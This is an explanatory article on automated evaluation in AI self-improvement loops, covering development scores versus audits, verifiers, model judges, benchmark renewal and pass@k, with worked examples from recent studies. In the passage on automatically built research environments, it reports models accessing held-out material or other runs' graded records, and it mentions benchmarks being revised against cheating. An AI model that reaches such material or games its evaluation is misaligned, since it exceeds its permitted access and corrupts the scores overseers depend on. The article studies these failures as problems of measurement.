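# Automated evaluation in AI self-improvement loops: measuring progress and deciding whether to continue

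## What the evaluation layer does in a self-improvement loop

A self-improvement loop is a repeated process in which an AI system proposes changes to itself, tests score those changes, and some of them are kept. The changes may affect a language model's numerical weights, its instructions or the software around it. One pass from proposed change to decision is a round. A loop can run for many rounds without a person looking at any of them, so it needs an evaluation layer, which automatically scores each new version and decides whether it replaces the old one and whether another round is worth running.

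A model that writes programs is the simplest example. The loop starts with a set of programming problems, each with unit tests, which run a program on given inputs and compare its output with the correct one. The model writes many solutions to each problem, and a script runs the tests and discards every solution that fails. The training code then fine-tunes the model on the solutions that passed, adjusting its weights to make such solutions more likely. The process then repeats with the new model. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) ran a loop of this kind on 2,342 introductory problems from the APPS collection, sampling 64 solutions per problem in each round, or about 150,000 programs.

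The unit tests in this loop check individual programs, so they do not show whether the fine-tuned model is better than the previous one. That requires testing both models on the same problems, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The benchmark problems should be held out (kept out of the training data), because a model can do well on familiar problems by reproducing remembered solutions. *Beyond Human Data* tracks scores by round on APPS test problems and on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

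The count of accepted solutions is a poor substitute for that comparison. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learns to write formal specifications of programs through a similar loop. The filter accepted 2,268 of 5,239 attempts (43%) in the first round, 1,248 of 3,778 (33%) in the second and 1,444 of 3,208 (45%) in the last. These rates are very weak evidence of whether the model improved, because the problems changed after the first round and the last round allowed up to 16 repairs per attempt, up from 8 in earlier rounds.

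A model can also get worse while the filter works as specified. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), Code Llama-7B, a small coding model, trained for five rounds on its own programs, with a filter removing those that did not compile. Its HumanEval score fell from 45% to 15% after one round and was 10% after five. The training loss, which fine-tuning minimizes, stayed between 0.04 and 0.05 throughout and so did not reveal the decline. Compiling is a far weaker check than passing unit tests, but a loop that filters with either one still needs to measure the model separately from its training data.

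### Measurement as the trigger of the next round

The term "evaluation layer" comes from *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, March 2026), a survey that describes a lifecycle with four processes. Data acquisition collects or generates training material, as when the model in the coding loop writes its 150,000 programs. Data selection filters that material. Model optimization is the fine-tuning. Inference refinement gets better answers out of a finished model without changing its weights, for instance by letting it run a program, read the error message and try again. An "autonomous evaluation layer" spans all four processes and can inspect the model, the data or the intermediate signals at any point. "Autonomous" means that no person labels or corrects anything while the loop runs, though the loop can still use outside components such as test suites and other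 models.

Their main claim about the layer is that measurement becomes "the trigger of the next iteration rather than a terminal report". An evaluation exposes a gap, and the gap determines what data the system gathers next. If the model's knowledge is out of date, the system searches new sources. If the model lacks experience of acting in some setting, it practises in an environment that provides it. If one skill lags, the system generates exercises for that skill. For example, a coding model that solves most string problems but fails on graph problems would spend the next round on graph problems.

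An earlier survey, *A Survey on Self-Evolution of Large Language Models* (Tao, Lin and colleagues, 2024), describes a cycle of experience acquisition, experience refinement, updating and evaluation. The evaluation results set the objective for the next cycle. Each objective combines an ability, such as reasoning, with a direction, such as higher accuracy. Yang and colleagues extend evaluation from the end of the cycle to every stage.

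Both surveys propose a way of organising loops, but many working loops have no such trigger. *Position* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) examines STaR, an early method that fine-tunes a model on the reasoning that led it to correct answers. STaR's designers fixed the procedure in advance, and the model does not monitor its own learning or change the procedure in response. The paper contrasts STaR with Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, keeps track of its skills and picks its own next tasks. Voyager outperformed versions that followed outside guidance, including a curriculum written by experts. This is some evidence for using measurement to direct the loop, though it comes from one agent in one game.

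Yang and colleagues give two reasons for automating the measurement. First, human graders are too slow and expensive. At one minute per program, a person would need about 2,500 hours to check a single round of the coding loop. Second, fixed benchmarks lose their value as the loop runs, because the model may come to solve nearly every problem or the problems may get into its training data. The survey cites a finding that model-generated training sets can contain reworded benchmark problems that standard text-matching checks miss.

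Replacing the benchmark in every round also has a drawback, because scores on different tests are hard to compare. *RSIV-Harness* (2026) describes a loop that improves a harness, meaning the instructions and code around a model, for a system that turns conversations into charts. It uses the same validation tasks in every round so that a change in the score can be attributed to the harness. *CARE* (2026) describes a compromise for customer-service agents, whose company rules change. Software builds a test from the current rules, then freezes it before any candidate takes it.

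The evaluation layer is therefore a large part of the engineering. *Regimes* (2026), which presents a loop for improving how a model uses long-term memory, estimates that the work is roughly 80% measurement and 20% search for improvements, based on building that one system. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, argues more broadly that every such loop relies on some signal as a substitute for human judgment, and that the quality of the substitute limits what the loop can achieve.

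### The parts of the loop in symbols

The notation below follows Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a study of how researchers evaluate self-improving systems.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the coding loop |
|---|---|---|
| S | current system | the model kept from the previous round |
| I | improver, the procedure that proposes changes | sampling, filtering and fine-tuning |
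| J | evaluator | unit tests on a set of benchmark problems |
| c | candidate | the newly fine-tuned model |
| r(c) | development score | share of benchmark problems on which c passes the tests |
| u(c) | true score | share c would solve correctly across all the problems that matter |
| e(c) | error | the difference between the two scores |

The relation between them is

r(c) = u(c) + e(c).

Only r(c) is observable. Nobody can run the candidate on every problem that matters, so u(c) must be estimated. The equation also assumes that both scores are on the same scale; otherwise their difference has no meaning. A subscript marks the round where it matters, so S_t is the system at round t.

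The loop is interested in the gain from S to c, and the error enters twice:

r(c) − r(S) = [u(c) − u(S)] + [e(c) − e(S)].

Suppose the old and new models both solve 50% of all relevant problems correctly, but the old model scores 52% on the tests and the new one scores 57%. The measured gain is five points, although the true gain is zero. The difference may be due to luck, because the benchmark is small and its problems happened to suit the new model. It may also arise because the tests have a flaw, such as never trying an empty input, and the new model writes more programs that pass only because of that flaw. Running more problems of the same type reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct the flaw.

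### Four decisions

The most frequent decision is whether to accept a change. The simplest promotion rule replaces S with c whenever r(c) is higher than r(S). *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting patches without testing them. The agent identifies the habit and proposes adding a line to its own instructions that tells it to run the tests first. It tries the new instructions on held-out coding tasks, and they become part of the next version if they meet the acceptance criteria. If they fail, the old version stays and the round still counts. Even a series of accepted changes does not guarantee progress. In one run of *Regimes*, the loop promoted five changes that made the prompt longer without making the answers more accurate. Part of the difficulty is that the scores are noisy,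 and the promotion rule has to allow for this.

Deciding whether to run another round is separate from deciding whether to accept a candidate. Another round may be worthwhile even after a candidate is rejected, and may add little after one is accepted. Each round requires more generating, filtering, training and testing, while the gains typically shrink, according to Yang and colleagues. They list when to stop among the field's open problems. Running too many rounds can waste computing time and also make the model worse, because performance may peak and then decline.

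If performance declines, the loop may have to return to an earlier version. Unlike rejecting a candidate, this undoes changes that the loop has already accepted, perhaps several rounds ago. *UCoder* (2025) trains coding models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on their own output, lists the scores of every round and marks the best round for each size. With such a record, developers can return to an earlier version if they saved its weights and the test did not change in between.

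The last decision, which Yang and colleagues' trigger affects, is what to work on next. *RSIV-Harness* puts verified successes on a protected list and turns to the remaining failures in the next round. The loop in *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) keeps a memory of failed attempts so that it does not propose them again. When its scores stop rising, it changes what it measures, because a plateau can mean either that the model has no more to gain or that the current measurement no longer detects its gains. A flat score alone doesn't show which is true, and this makes it harder to decide whether to stop.

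### Rewards, development signals and audits

A score can also serve as a reward, the number that training is meant to raise. In the coding loop, each program's reward is pass or fail, and only programs that pass go into training. For tasks without a test like this, such as writing a helpful reply, developers often use a model judge. This can be a reward model, which is a second model trained to predict how good people would find an answer, or a language model asked to grade the answers directly.

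A reward is applied to single answers, many thousands of times per round, to change the weights, while a promotion score is applied once to a whole version to decide what happens to it. In practice, one evaluator often does both, so its flaws affect both training and promotion. For example, if the tests used to filter training data never try an empty input, they let through programs that fail on one, and the model learns to write more of them. When the same tests are used for promotion, they give the resulting model full marks despite this fault. A second set of tests that included empty inputs would catch it at the promotion stage.

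Some loops separate the judgments used to improve a model from the evaluation of its progress. In *S3Gym* (2026), a language model plays games, judges its own decisions and turns the experience into notes or training examples. A separate stage then evaluates the updated model on stricter, held-out versions of the games. *CARE* introduces the separation earlier by using an outside model to find and diagnose the agent's failures, on the reasoning that an agent diagnosing itself would reinforce its own errors.

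Chen and colleagues use the term "development signal" for any feedback that guides the loop's proposals, rankings or acceptances, which includes both rewards and promotion scores. They contrast it with an audit, an evaluation that played no part in those choices and checks the claimed gain afterwards. The audit's tasks must never have helped to select a change, a version or a training setting, and its grader must not share the systematic errors of the evaluator that guided the loop. Even a good audit only estimates u(c), with an error of its own.

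Chen and colleagues point to two cases where the signals diverged. In one, a model was trained against its own judgments, and its judge accepted more and more of its answers, but its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In the other, changes to a robot's skills repeatedly passed their tests, but the robot never completed the target task.

Whether a test is an audit depends on how people use it. In the coding loop, HumanEval can be used to audit the gain as long as nobody acts on its scores. Once a researcher compares all rounds on HumanEval and keeps the best one, HumanEval becomes part of the development signal, even though none of its problems entered the training data. "Held out from training" is a weaker condition than "held out from selection", and researchers do not always say which they mean.

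Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. They classified 54 (60%) as evaluating on tasks not used for any selection, and another 14 as evaluating on tasks also used to make choices. Only 10 of the 90 reported development and audit scores side by side for the same rounds. An AI assistant did much of the classification, and it seems to have overcounted the studies with separate evaluation tasks. People also coded a random sample that included 22 of the 90 studies, and found that 45% of those 22 had properly separate tasks.

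## Which signals can measure progress

Development signals and audits both need an evaluator, and the kind of evaluator largely determines where the error e(c) comes from. Verifiers, such as proof checkers, unit tests and stored answers, check an answer by a fixed rule or by running it. Other evaluators learn to grade from examples, and those that need the fewest resources use only the model's own output.

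### Proof checkers, tests and reference answers

A formal proof checker is a program that reads a proof written in a formal language such as Lean and accepts it only if every step follows from earlier ones by permitted rules. Checking takes little compute, and a false proof has almost no chance of passing, so a theorem-proving loop can run for many rounds without training on false proofs. Most of the effort goes into writing the theorem in the formal language, and the checker cannot detect a statement that differs from the intended one. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the checker will accept a proof of that. Proof checkers cover mathematics and the few programs that have a specification.

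Unit tests can check any program that runs, but they require writing the tests and executing the code, and they miss whatever the tests do not exercise. In *Terminal-RSI* (2026), two successive versions of a command-line agent both passed every check on a task about detecting drift in data, although one had probed a few quantities and the other had repaired six modules of the software. The paper describes this as a gap in the verifier's coverage. When a model writes its own tests, it also tends to repeat any misreading of the problem in them.

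Careful construction reduces these flaws but doesn't remove them. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating verifiers, notes that benchmark verifiers contain flaws even after costly expert review. It adds that coding agents find verifiers harder to write than ordinary programs because they can run tests on a program but have none to run on a verifier. A verifier also checks only the evidence an attempt leaves behind, such as files, and not everything the agent had access to during the attempt.

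A loop can check a model's answers against stored correct answers, called reference answers. Someone has to solve each problem first, but the comparison then takes almost no compute. It works only for short answers with one correct form, and it ignores the reasoning. On a four-option question, a model that guesses at random 16 times has a 99% chance of picking the right option at least once. A loop that keeps every correct attempt will then train on the reasoning that accompanied the guess.

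Most working self-improvement loops measure progress against a target that a machine can check. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) examined 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% had a closed target of this kind, meaning a test suite, an exact answer, a multiple-choice label or a numeric objective.

### Reward models and model judges

Developers typically train a reward model on human comparisons. People choose the better of two answers, and the model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Collecting the comparisons is a large initial expense, but each score then takes one pass through the model. The method works for any task where people can compare answers. The model misses faults that the raters missed, and it becomes unreliable on answers unlike those in its training data.

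A process reward model scores each step of a solution, whereas most reward models score only the finished answer. In mathematics, for instance, people mark individual lines of many solutions as right or wrong, and the model learns to predict those marks for new solutions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites an experiment by Lightman and colleagues in which scoring each step worked better than scoring only the final answer, but labelling the steps took substantial human effort. A later method, ReST-MCTS*, avoids some of that effort by estimating step scores from a search over possible continuations.

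The survey gives an economic argument for putting more resources into process scores. An outcome check takes few resources but teaches the model little beyond the problem at hand, whereas a corrected procedure can help with every later problem of the same structure. This argument rests on analogy, with no measured rate of return. The evidence that outcome checks miss bad reasoning is stronger. In one simulated physics study that the survey cites, agents reached the correct answer while defending a mechanism that their own data contradicted, and an outcome check would have given them full marks. However, a process grader designed around a standard method may mark down an unusual but valid one.

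A language model used as a judge receives the task, the answer and sometimes a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns a grade or a preference. Each grade takes one model call, and the method works for nearly any task that words can describe. The survey reports about 80% agreement between such judges and people, with known biases towards longer answers and the judge's own style. That may be enough to rank two models that differ clearly, but it is much weaker evidence of a small gain between consecutive rounds, because the biases alone could produce one.

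Rubrics make a grade easier to inspect. BinEval splits an overall judgment into yes-or-no questions and combines the verdicts, so a developer can see which criterion an answer failed. A quality that the rubric omits still has no effect on the score, and judges can apply the same rubric very differently. In *RSI-Forge*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) asked human experts and a panel of three AI judges to rate 90 automatically built research tasks from 1 to 5 on nine dimensions. The experts averaged 4.24 and the judges 4.54. The gap was widest on whether a task leaves room for progress after a single good idea, which the experts rated 3.09 and the judges 3.98. Some experts had based their ratings on results from AI systems attempting the tasks, which the judges never received, so part of the gap reflects different information. Only one expert rated each task, so the study cannot show how much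 experts disagree with each other.

### Agreement and confidence

A loop without labels or a judge can use a majority vote. The model answers the same question many times, and the loop treats the most common answer as correct and rewards every attempt that matches it. The only overhead is the extra sampling. The method works when a program can check whether two answers are equal, so it suits numerical problems much better than essays.

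A majority vote amplifies whatever the model already tends to do. If a question has two possible answers and each of 25 independent attempts has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If that chance is 40%, the majority is right only about 15% of the time, and more attempts make it worse. Training on the majority answer therefore helps on the first kind of question and does harm on the second, and the vote doesn't show which kind a question is. Agreement is also a poor measure of progress, because it reaches 100% if the model always gives the same answer, right or wrong. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* cites a study of models that process both images and text, in which rewarding agreement could increase it while the models made too little use of the image.

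The model's confidence is even easier to obtain. A program can read the probability that the model assigned to its answer, or ask the model to state a percentage. Both methods work on any task, but they cannot detect mistakes made with high confidence. Tan and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that rewards tied to confidence reinforce those mistakes. Confidence is useful only where it is calibrated, for instance where about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Checking this requires a stronger evaluator.

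The Mirror Loop study ran ten rounds of self-critique on models from three providers, with no outside information. Informational change fell by 55% over the rounds, and a single verification step in the third round was enough to raise it again. This metric measures how much a text changes, not whether it improves, so the experiment is stronger evidence that self-critique stalls than that quality declines.

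### The verification hierarchy

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers that appeared in July 2026, arranges these signals in a "verification hierarchy" with four levels:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers.
2. Execution feedback, which includes tests, compilers and benchmarks.
3. Learned judges, which include reward models and language-model judges.
4. Intrinsic signals, such as self-agreement and confidence.

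Signals nearer the top are more reliable but cover fewer tasks. The survey's central claim is that demonstrated self-improvement is also stronger nearer the top. Its best examples are FunSearch, which discovered new mathematical constructions by writing and scoring programs, and AlphaEvolve, a Google coding agent whose results included faster matrix-multiplication code for Google's AI infrastructure. Both score every candidate automatically. At the bottom, the survey finds that methods in which a model criticises its own answers lasted mainly where researchers added an outside check.

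The survey's size adds less support than it seems to. It classified papers by theme and by keywords in titles and abstracts, and a single annotator made the corrections. The categories record what a system improves, such as its weights or its evaluator. Testing the claim would require knowing how strong the evaluator was and how much the true score rose, which the categories do not record. The survey calls the pattern qualitative and "not a measured law". A proper test of the hierarchy would require coding the full text of the papers, as *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* did with 114 studies for a different question.

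There is also a selection problem, because a strong verifier both guides a loop and makes its gains easy to demonstrate. If a loop made a model better at writing fiction, the improvement would be much harder to demonstrate, even if it were large. Researchers also build most of their systems around checkable targets, as the count in *MetaRSI / RSI2* suggests, so there are few loops with weaker verifiers to compare.

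The survey contains counterexamples to the hierarchy in both directions. Lin trained models to write code with a verifiable reward, and the success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to nearly zero, so a strong signal is not sufficient. Models have also improved with weaker signals. "Embarrassingly simple self-distillation" improved code generation by fine-tuning a model on its own samples, with no verifier. Self-Verified Distillation improved mathematics, science and coding with the model's own checks as the only filter. Establishing such gains still requires an outside test, so these results are evidence against using the hierarchy to choose training signals more than against using it to choose how to measure progress.

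The levels also overlap. Tests rank above judges, but a competent judge with a detailed rubric may catch faults that a thin test suite misses. The compile-only filter in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* is a second-level signal, and the model trained on the code that passed it got worse in the first round. A signal's coverage matters as much as its level, and a developer has to examine the particular tests to know what they cover.

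### Renewing the test

A benchmark that the model has nearly solved can measure little further progress. If the model already solves 98 of 100 problems, only the remaining two can show a gain. The University of Cambridge's *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026) describes the test as a ceiling on the loop, since the loop keeps only what scores higher.

Developers renew tests in two main ways. They can maintain a live benchmark by adding recent material at intervals, such as problems published after the model's training data was collected. They can also generate variants, using either a program that changes a problem's numbers or structure and recomputes the answer, or a model that writes new tasks. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) names AutoBencher and BenchAgents as tools that automate building and refining benchmarks. In its own experiment, an agent designs a new evaluator, which is tested on how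 closely it reproduces the scores of hidden models on an established benchmark. An evaluator that does this well may be cheaper to run, but it will also reproduce the benchmark's blind spots.

Updating a benchmark makes its new scores hard to compare with the old ones. On the leaderboards of Snorkel AI, a data company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves 42.7% of Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of agents that work in a command-line terminal, and 53.9% of version 4.0. A loop that used version 3.0 in one round and 4.0 in the next would have recorded an 11-point gain even if the model had not changed. Smaller revisions can have a similar effect. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay on a personal website, says that Terminal-Bench now has point releases, mostly to make tasks harder to cheat on.

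Keeping some items in both versions of a test lets developers link the scores. Suppose the old test has 100 problems, and the new one keeps all of them and adds 100 more. The previous model solved 60% of the old test, and the new model solves 55% of the new one, which looks like a decline. But if the new model solves 66 of the shared problems and 44 of the added ones, it has gained six points on the shared problems, and the added ones are harder. Shared items are the oldest, so they are the most likely to have leaked into training data or influenced earlier choices. Developers therefore need to replace them gradually.

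If the previous model's weights still exist, running it on the new test avoids this problem. Models tested on both versions also provide a rough way to compare scores across them. Claude Fable 5 went from 34.1% to 44.5% between the same two versions of Terminal-Bench, a shift close to Opus 5's. Two models are too few to show that every model shifts by the same amount, and the test conditions may also have changed.

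### Interactive environments

Unlike a list of questions, an interactive environment can represent work in which an agent acts for hours and responds to what happens. The agent works in a code repository or a simulator, for example, where it runs commands, observes the results and tries again. An evaluator then scores the final state or the program that the agent leaves behind.

*RSI-Env* (2026) gives an agent up to ten iterations of three hours each to improve itself. The agent may write its own tests and compare candidates, and it must keep a journal of hypotheses, failures and data sources. A separate controller runs the formal evaluation without revealing the results or the benchmark's name to the agent. The agent's own tests therefore guide development, and the controller's evaluation can serve as an audit.

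Building such environments takes a lot of work, and when that work is automated, the hard part becomes getting the evaluator right. Wang and colleagues used three AI agents to turn published papers into research tasks. One wrote the task and its evaluator, another reimplemented the paper's method without seeing the first agent's version, and the third reviewed the result. They started 213 attempts and accepted 180 environments, at a median of 170 million model tokens each. Of the accepted environments, 79% had needed at least one repair. An AI model then sorted the repair records by defect. In 66% of the records, a check could not detect the failure it was meant to catch, and in 54%, a check inspected the wrong copy of the code.

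Some faults remained after the review. Wang and colleagues ran four models on 120 of the environments, and in 22 of the 480 series of sessions, the model accessed held-out material or another run's graded record. Excluding those series changed each model's median score by at most 0.006, so the leaks had little effect on this comparison. In a loop that trained on the scores, however, the model could learn to look for such leaks.

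### Benchmarks that rerun the result

In two recent benchmarks for improvement loops, the agent submits a method, and a separate evaluator reruns it where the agent cannot interfere. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve training algorithms. Each of its ten tasks starts from a research repository, such as one for pruning a language model or fine-tuning an image generator. The agent has four hours on one GPU to edit the code and can check a low-compute proxy score any number of times. It submits only source code, which a fresh machine runs for up to 12 hours. An evaluator fixed in advance then scores the resulting model. The repository's original code goes through the same procedure, so the source code is the only planned difference between the two runs.

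The ten tasks use different metrics, so Chi and colleagues convert each result to a common scale. An uninformative model scores 0, the original algorithm 0.1 and the best possible value 1. For results better than the original,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (new − original) / (best − original).

The formula uses logarithms for perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. The original pruning code yields a perplexity of 53.4. Reducing it to 16.2 closes 30% of the distance to a perfect value of 1 on a log scale, for a score of 0.37.

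Chi and colleagues ran 29 configurations of six systems once on each of ten tasks. The mean score was 0.166, and 124 of the 290 attempts scored below 0.1. Most of those 124 made the algorithm worse, and 19 produced no usable model. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 0.250. Its best configuration averaged 0.288, but only 0.209 without the one task where imitating an optimal solver's moves gave a perfect score.

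A language model also classified what each submission changed, which adds some information about process to the outcome score. Of 263 submissions, 141 changed only how the run was executed, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learns, such as its objective or data, and their average score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger systems made this second kind of change more often, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the changes alone.

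The hidden evaluation is also limited because, in some tasks, the proxy score and the final score use data from the same collection. The agent cannot query the final score, but it may still have tuned its method to examples that the evaluator later uses.

RSI-Exam, which Wang and colleagues credit to a group called Aiming Lab, covers a wider range of research. *Environments for Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, an undated web page that offers training environments, illustrates the procedure with a chip-design task. The agent receives sample circuits and a crude program that gives every gate the strongest drive. It can rewrite the program and score it on the samples any number of times. The final program runs once, offline, on hidden circuits, and an illegal design scores zero. In version 0.1 of the exam, the mean hidden score over 88 tasks was 0.464 for Opus 5, 0.433 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6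 Sol and 0.309 for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the lowest of nine models. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra do not appear in these results or in those of AI4AI-Bench.

*RSI-Bench* has the same subtitle and design as RSI-Exam and is probably the same benchmark under another name. Its tasks come from domain experts, and a final reviewer reads a complete agent run to check whether the score rose for a genuine reason. On its scale, the starting method scores 0, a reference solution 0.3, the state of the art 0.6 and an upper bound 1. If RSI-Exam uses the same scale, Opus 5's average is about midway between a reference solution and the state of the art.

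Opus 5 has very different scores on three benchmarks of this type, largely because each scale has its own fixed points.

| Benchmark | Starting method | Meaning of 1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSI-Forge, from Wang and colleagues | 0 | a theoretical bound or an idealised solution | 0.800 (median, 120 tasks) |
| RSI-Exam | 0 | an upper bound, if it shares the scale of *RSI-Bench* | 0.464 (mean, 88 tasks) |
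| AI4AI-Bench, from Chi and colleagues | 0.1 | the best possible value of the metric | 0.250 (mean, 10 tasks) |

*RSIGym* (2026) uses a simpler scale, the share of the remaining gap that a system closes. Going from 80% to 90% on a test counts as 0.5, and so does going from 20% to 60%. This allows averaging over tests with different starting points, but it assumes the two gains are worth the same.

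A high score on RSI-Exam or AI4AI-Bench shows that an agent can improve a method within one task. Measuring whether that experience makes the agent better at the next task requires a different design. *RecurSciBench* (2026), for example, lets agents accumulate experience on some scientific tasks and then tests them on new ones.

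## What counts as a capability gain across rounds

Suppose a loop runs for five rounds and its score rises in every one. The researchers might report that the final system is better than the first, that the gains build up from round to round, that the loop gives gains whenever it runs, that the improver has become better at producing gains, or even that its own gains are growing. Chen and colleagues treat these as five separate claims, and a rising score alone establishes none of them.

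| Claim | Evidence it needs | Weaker evidence that doesn't suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Product: the final system is better than the initial one | An audit of both on held-out tasks, with equal evaluation budgets and an independent grader | A higher development score, or a count of accepted changes |
| Accumulation: gains build up by round | Audit scores for each retained version on one fixed set of tasks | Development scores by round, or a single audit at the end |
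| Repeatability: the loop gives gains when rerun | Two or more complete runs from the same start, each with an audit, and the spread between them | Repeated tests of one final system |
| Improver gain: a later improver beats an earlier one | Both improvers applied to the same starting system with the same budget, with audits of the results | A better final system, or a longer series of gains |
| Compounding: the improver's gains grow | Several such comparisons over a stated number of rounds, with the total cost | Accelerating development scores |

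The claims do not build on one another. A loop may end with a better system every time it runs even though some rounds lower the score, which would support repeatability but not accumulation. Many useful loops have an improver that never changes, and these can still satisfy the first three claims.

A development score can't establish even the product claim. A loop that scores many useless candidates and keeps the highest scorer will still show a gain, and an audit grader that shares the development evaluator's bias may confirm it. Chen and colleagues report that the Mendel Gödel Machine, a loop that rewrites coding agents, raised accuracy on the 60 tasks that guided it from 50.8% to 93.2%, but the resulting agent gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks. Those benchmarks are different tests, so overfitting may not explain the whole difference. In RRSI, a study of harness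 improvement, the version with the highest development score, 92.8, averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar kinds of task, within a point of the starting harness.

### Accuracy and breadth

An audit can also show a gain on one measure and miss a loss on another. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@1 is the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt, averaged over all problems. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model solves problem i with probability p_i on each independent attempt, then

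pass@1 = average of p_i

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k.

Pass@1 and pass@32 can move in opposite directions. Suppose the old model has a 40% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 40%, and its pass@32 is nearly 100% because it will solve almost every problem at least once in 32 attempts. The new model always solves 60 of the problems and never solves the other 40. Pass@1 has risen to 60%, but pass@32 has dropped to 60%.

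A loop that trains a model on its own correct answers could produce such a change, because each round reinforces the methods that already work. Yang and colleagues note that this self-selection tends to make a model's language less varied. A loss of breadth also limits later rounds, since a problem the model never solves adds no correct answers to the training data.

Wu, Li and Liu (2024) studied this in *Progress or Regress?* with three open models, LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. The tasks were commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA), mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH) and short programs (MBPP). Each model was first trained on the supplied answers. In each later round, it wrote 50 answers to every training problem, and a script marked them right or wrong. One procedure fine-tuned the model on the correct answers. Another used direct preference optimization, which trains a model to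 prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, and a third alternated between the two.

Pass@1 rose on all four benchmarks with all three procedures, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. LLaMA-2-7B improved most on GSM8K, from 41.6% to 53.9%, while LLaMA3-8B gained less than three points on MBPP. These figures come from whichever round scored best on the test, so they probably overstate the gains a little.

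Wu and colleagues then examined which problems later models had improved on, how varied the models' solutions were, and how well they performed on out-of-distribution problems, meaning problems unlike those in training. Variety and out-of-distribution performance fell as pass@1 rose, a pattern they named "self-improvement reversal". The models are now old and small, but the study established that pass@1 can rise while a model gets worse in ways that pass@1 doesn't measure.

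Later work found a milder pattern. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) put Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, through three rounds of self-training. On KK, a set of logic puzzles, pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 rose from 78.0% to 78.8%. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, pass@1 rose from 75.8% to 78.3% and pass@32 from 93.8% to 94.0%. The mathematics result is weaker evidence because pass@32 had little room to rise. On the puzzles, it could have risen by 22 points but rose by less than one. The model had mostly become more reliable on problems it could already solve with enough attempts.

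This does not contradict the 2024 result, because pass@32 counts the problems a model can solve, not the different ways it solves them. A model could lose most of its alternative solutions and keep the same pass@32. Pass@k also means little when a model can guess the answer, as on multiple-choice questions.

A model can also lose abilities outside the target task. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that simple self-improvement procedures raised the target score but damaged secondary abilities that the score did not measure. In one run, the target score also collapsed, as Qwen-2.5-7B's pass@1 on competitive programming fell from 81% after 50 training steps to nearly zero by step 200.

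If a loop raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged, whether that counts as a capability gain depends on what is being claimed. Someone who asks the model once and uses the answer benefits from the higher pass@1. But a claim that the loop taught the model to solve new problems needs evidence that it now solves problems the initial model could not solve even with many attempts.

### Scores by round and across runs

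Accumulation is easiest to judge when researchers report audit scores beside the development scores for the same rounds. *ECG-RSI* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a loop that trains a model to interpret electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The loop uses a feedback set of 3,000 questions to find what the current model gets wrong. It then trains three candidates from that model, each on a different mixture of 10,000 new questions plus the earlier training data. One mixture concentrates on weak categories, one contrasts conditions that the model confuses, and one changes the difficulty and type of question. The loop chooses which candidate to keep using a separate selection set. It does not use the seven external benchmarks for any of these choices.

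| Round | Error on the feedback set | Reduction (points) | Mean score on seven external benchmarks | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.63% | | 30.15 | |
| 1 | 32.77% | 6.87 | 43.22 | 13.07 |
| 2 | 26.77% | 6.00 | 46.23 | 3.01 |
| 3 | 21.33% | 5.43 | 46.61 | 0.38 |

The feedback error fell by a similar amount in each round, while the external gain almost disappeared. Someone looking only at the feedback set would have expected the third round to be nearly as productive as the second. The selection set was a better guide, since the chosen candidate's score on it rose by 2.42 points in the second round and 0.95 in the third.

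Scores on four of the seven external benchmarks fell in the third and last round, by between 0.15 and 1.37 points, although Wang and colleagues mention only three of these declines in their discussion. The overall gain was 0.38, while the standard deviation they give for the first-round average is 1.40. If the later averages vary as much, the third round may have added nothing. However, accuracy on LUDB, an ECG dataset not included in the average, rose by 3.96 points in that round, so the plateau depends partly on which tests are averaged.

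The number of rounds also matters, because an audit after one round can favour a strategy that later falls behind. Wang and colleagues compared their method with two other strategies for running the loop. One of them, which they call "chain", led their method by 44.20 to 43.22 after the first round but finished 2.91 points behind it.

The loop may also have contributed little to an audited gain. Chen and colleagues therefore ask for a budget-matched comparator, which uses the same resources in a simpler way, for example on more attempts by the initial system. The second round of the ECG loop included a similar comparison, with every option starting from the same first-round model. Adding 10,000 ordinary questions raised the score by 0.93 points. A fixed mixture that included questions about artificially edited ECGs raised it by 2.34, and using the feedback to choose the mixture raised it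 by 3.01. The feedback therefore accounts for 0.67 of the 3.01 points, and most of the rest came from the new type of data.

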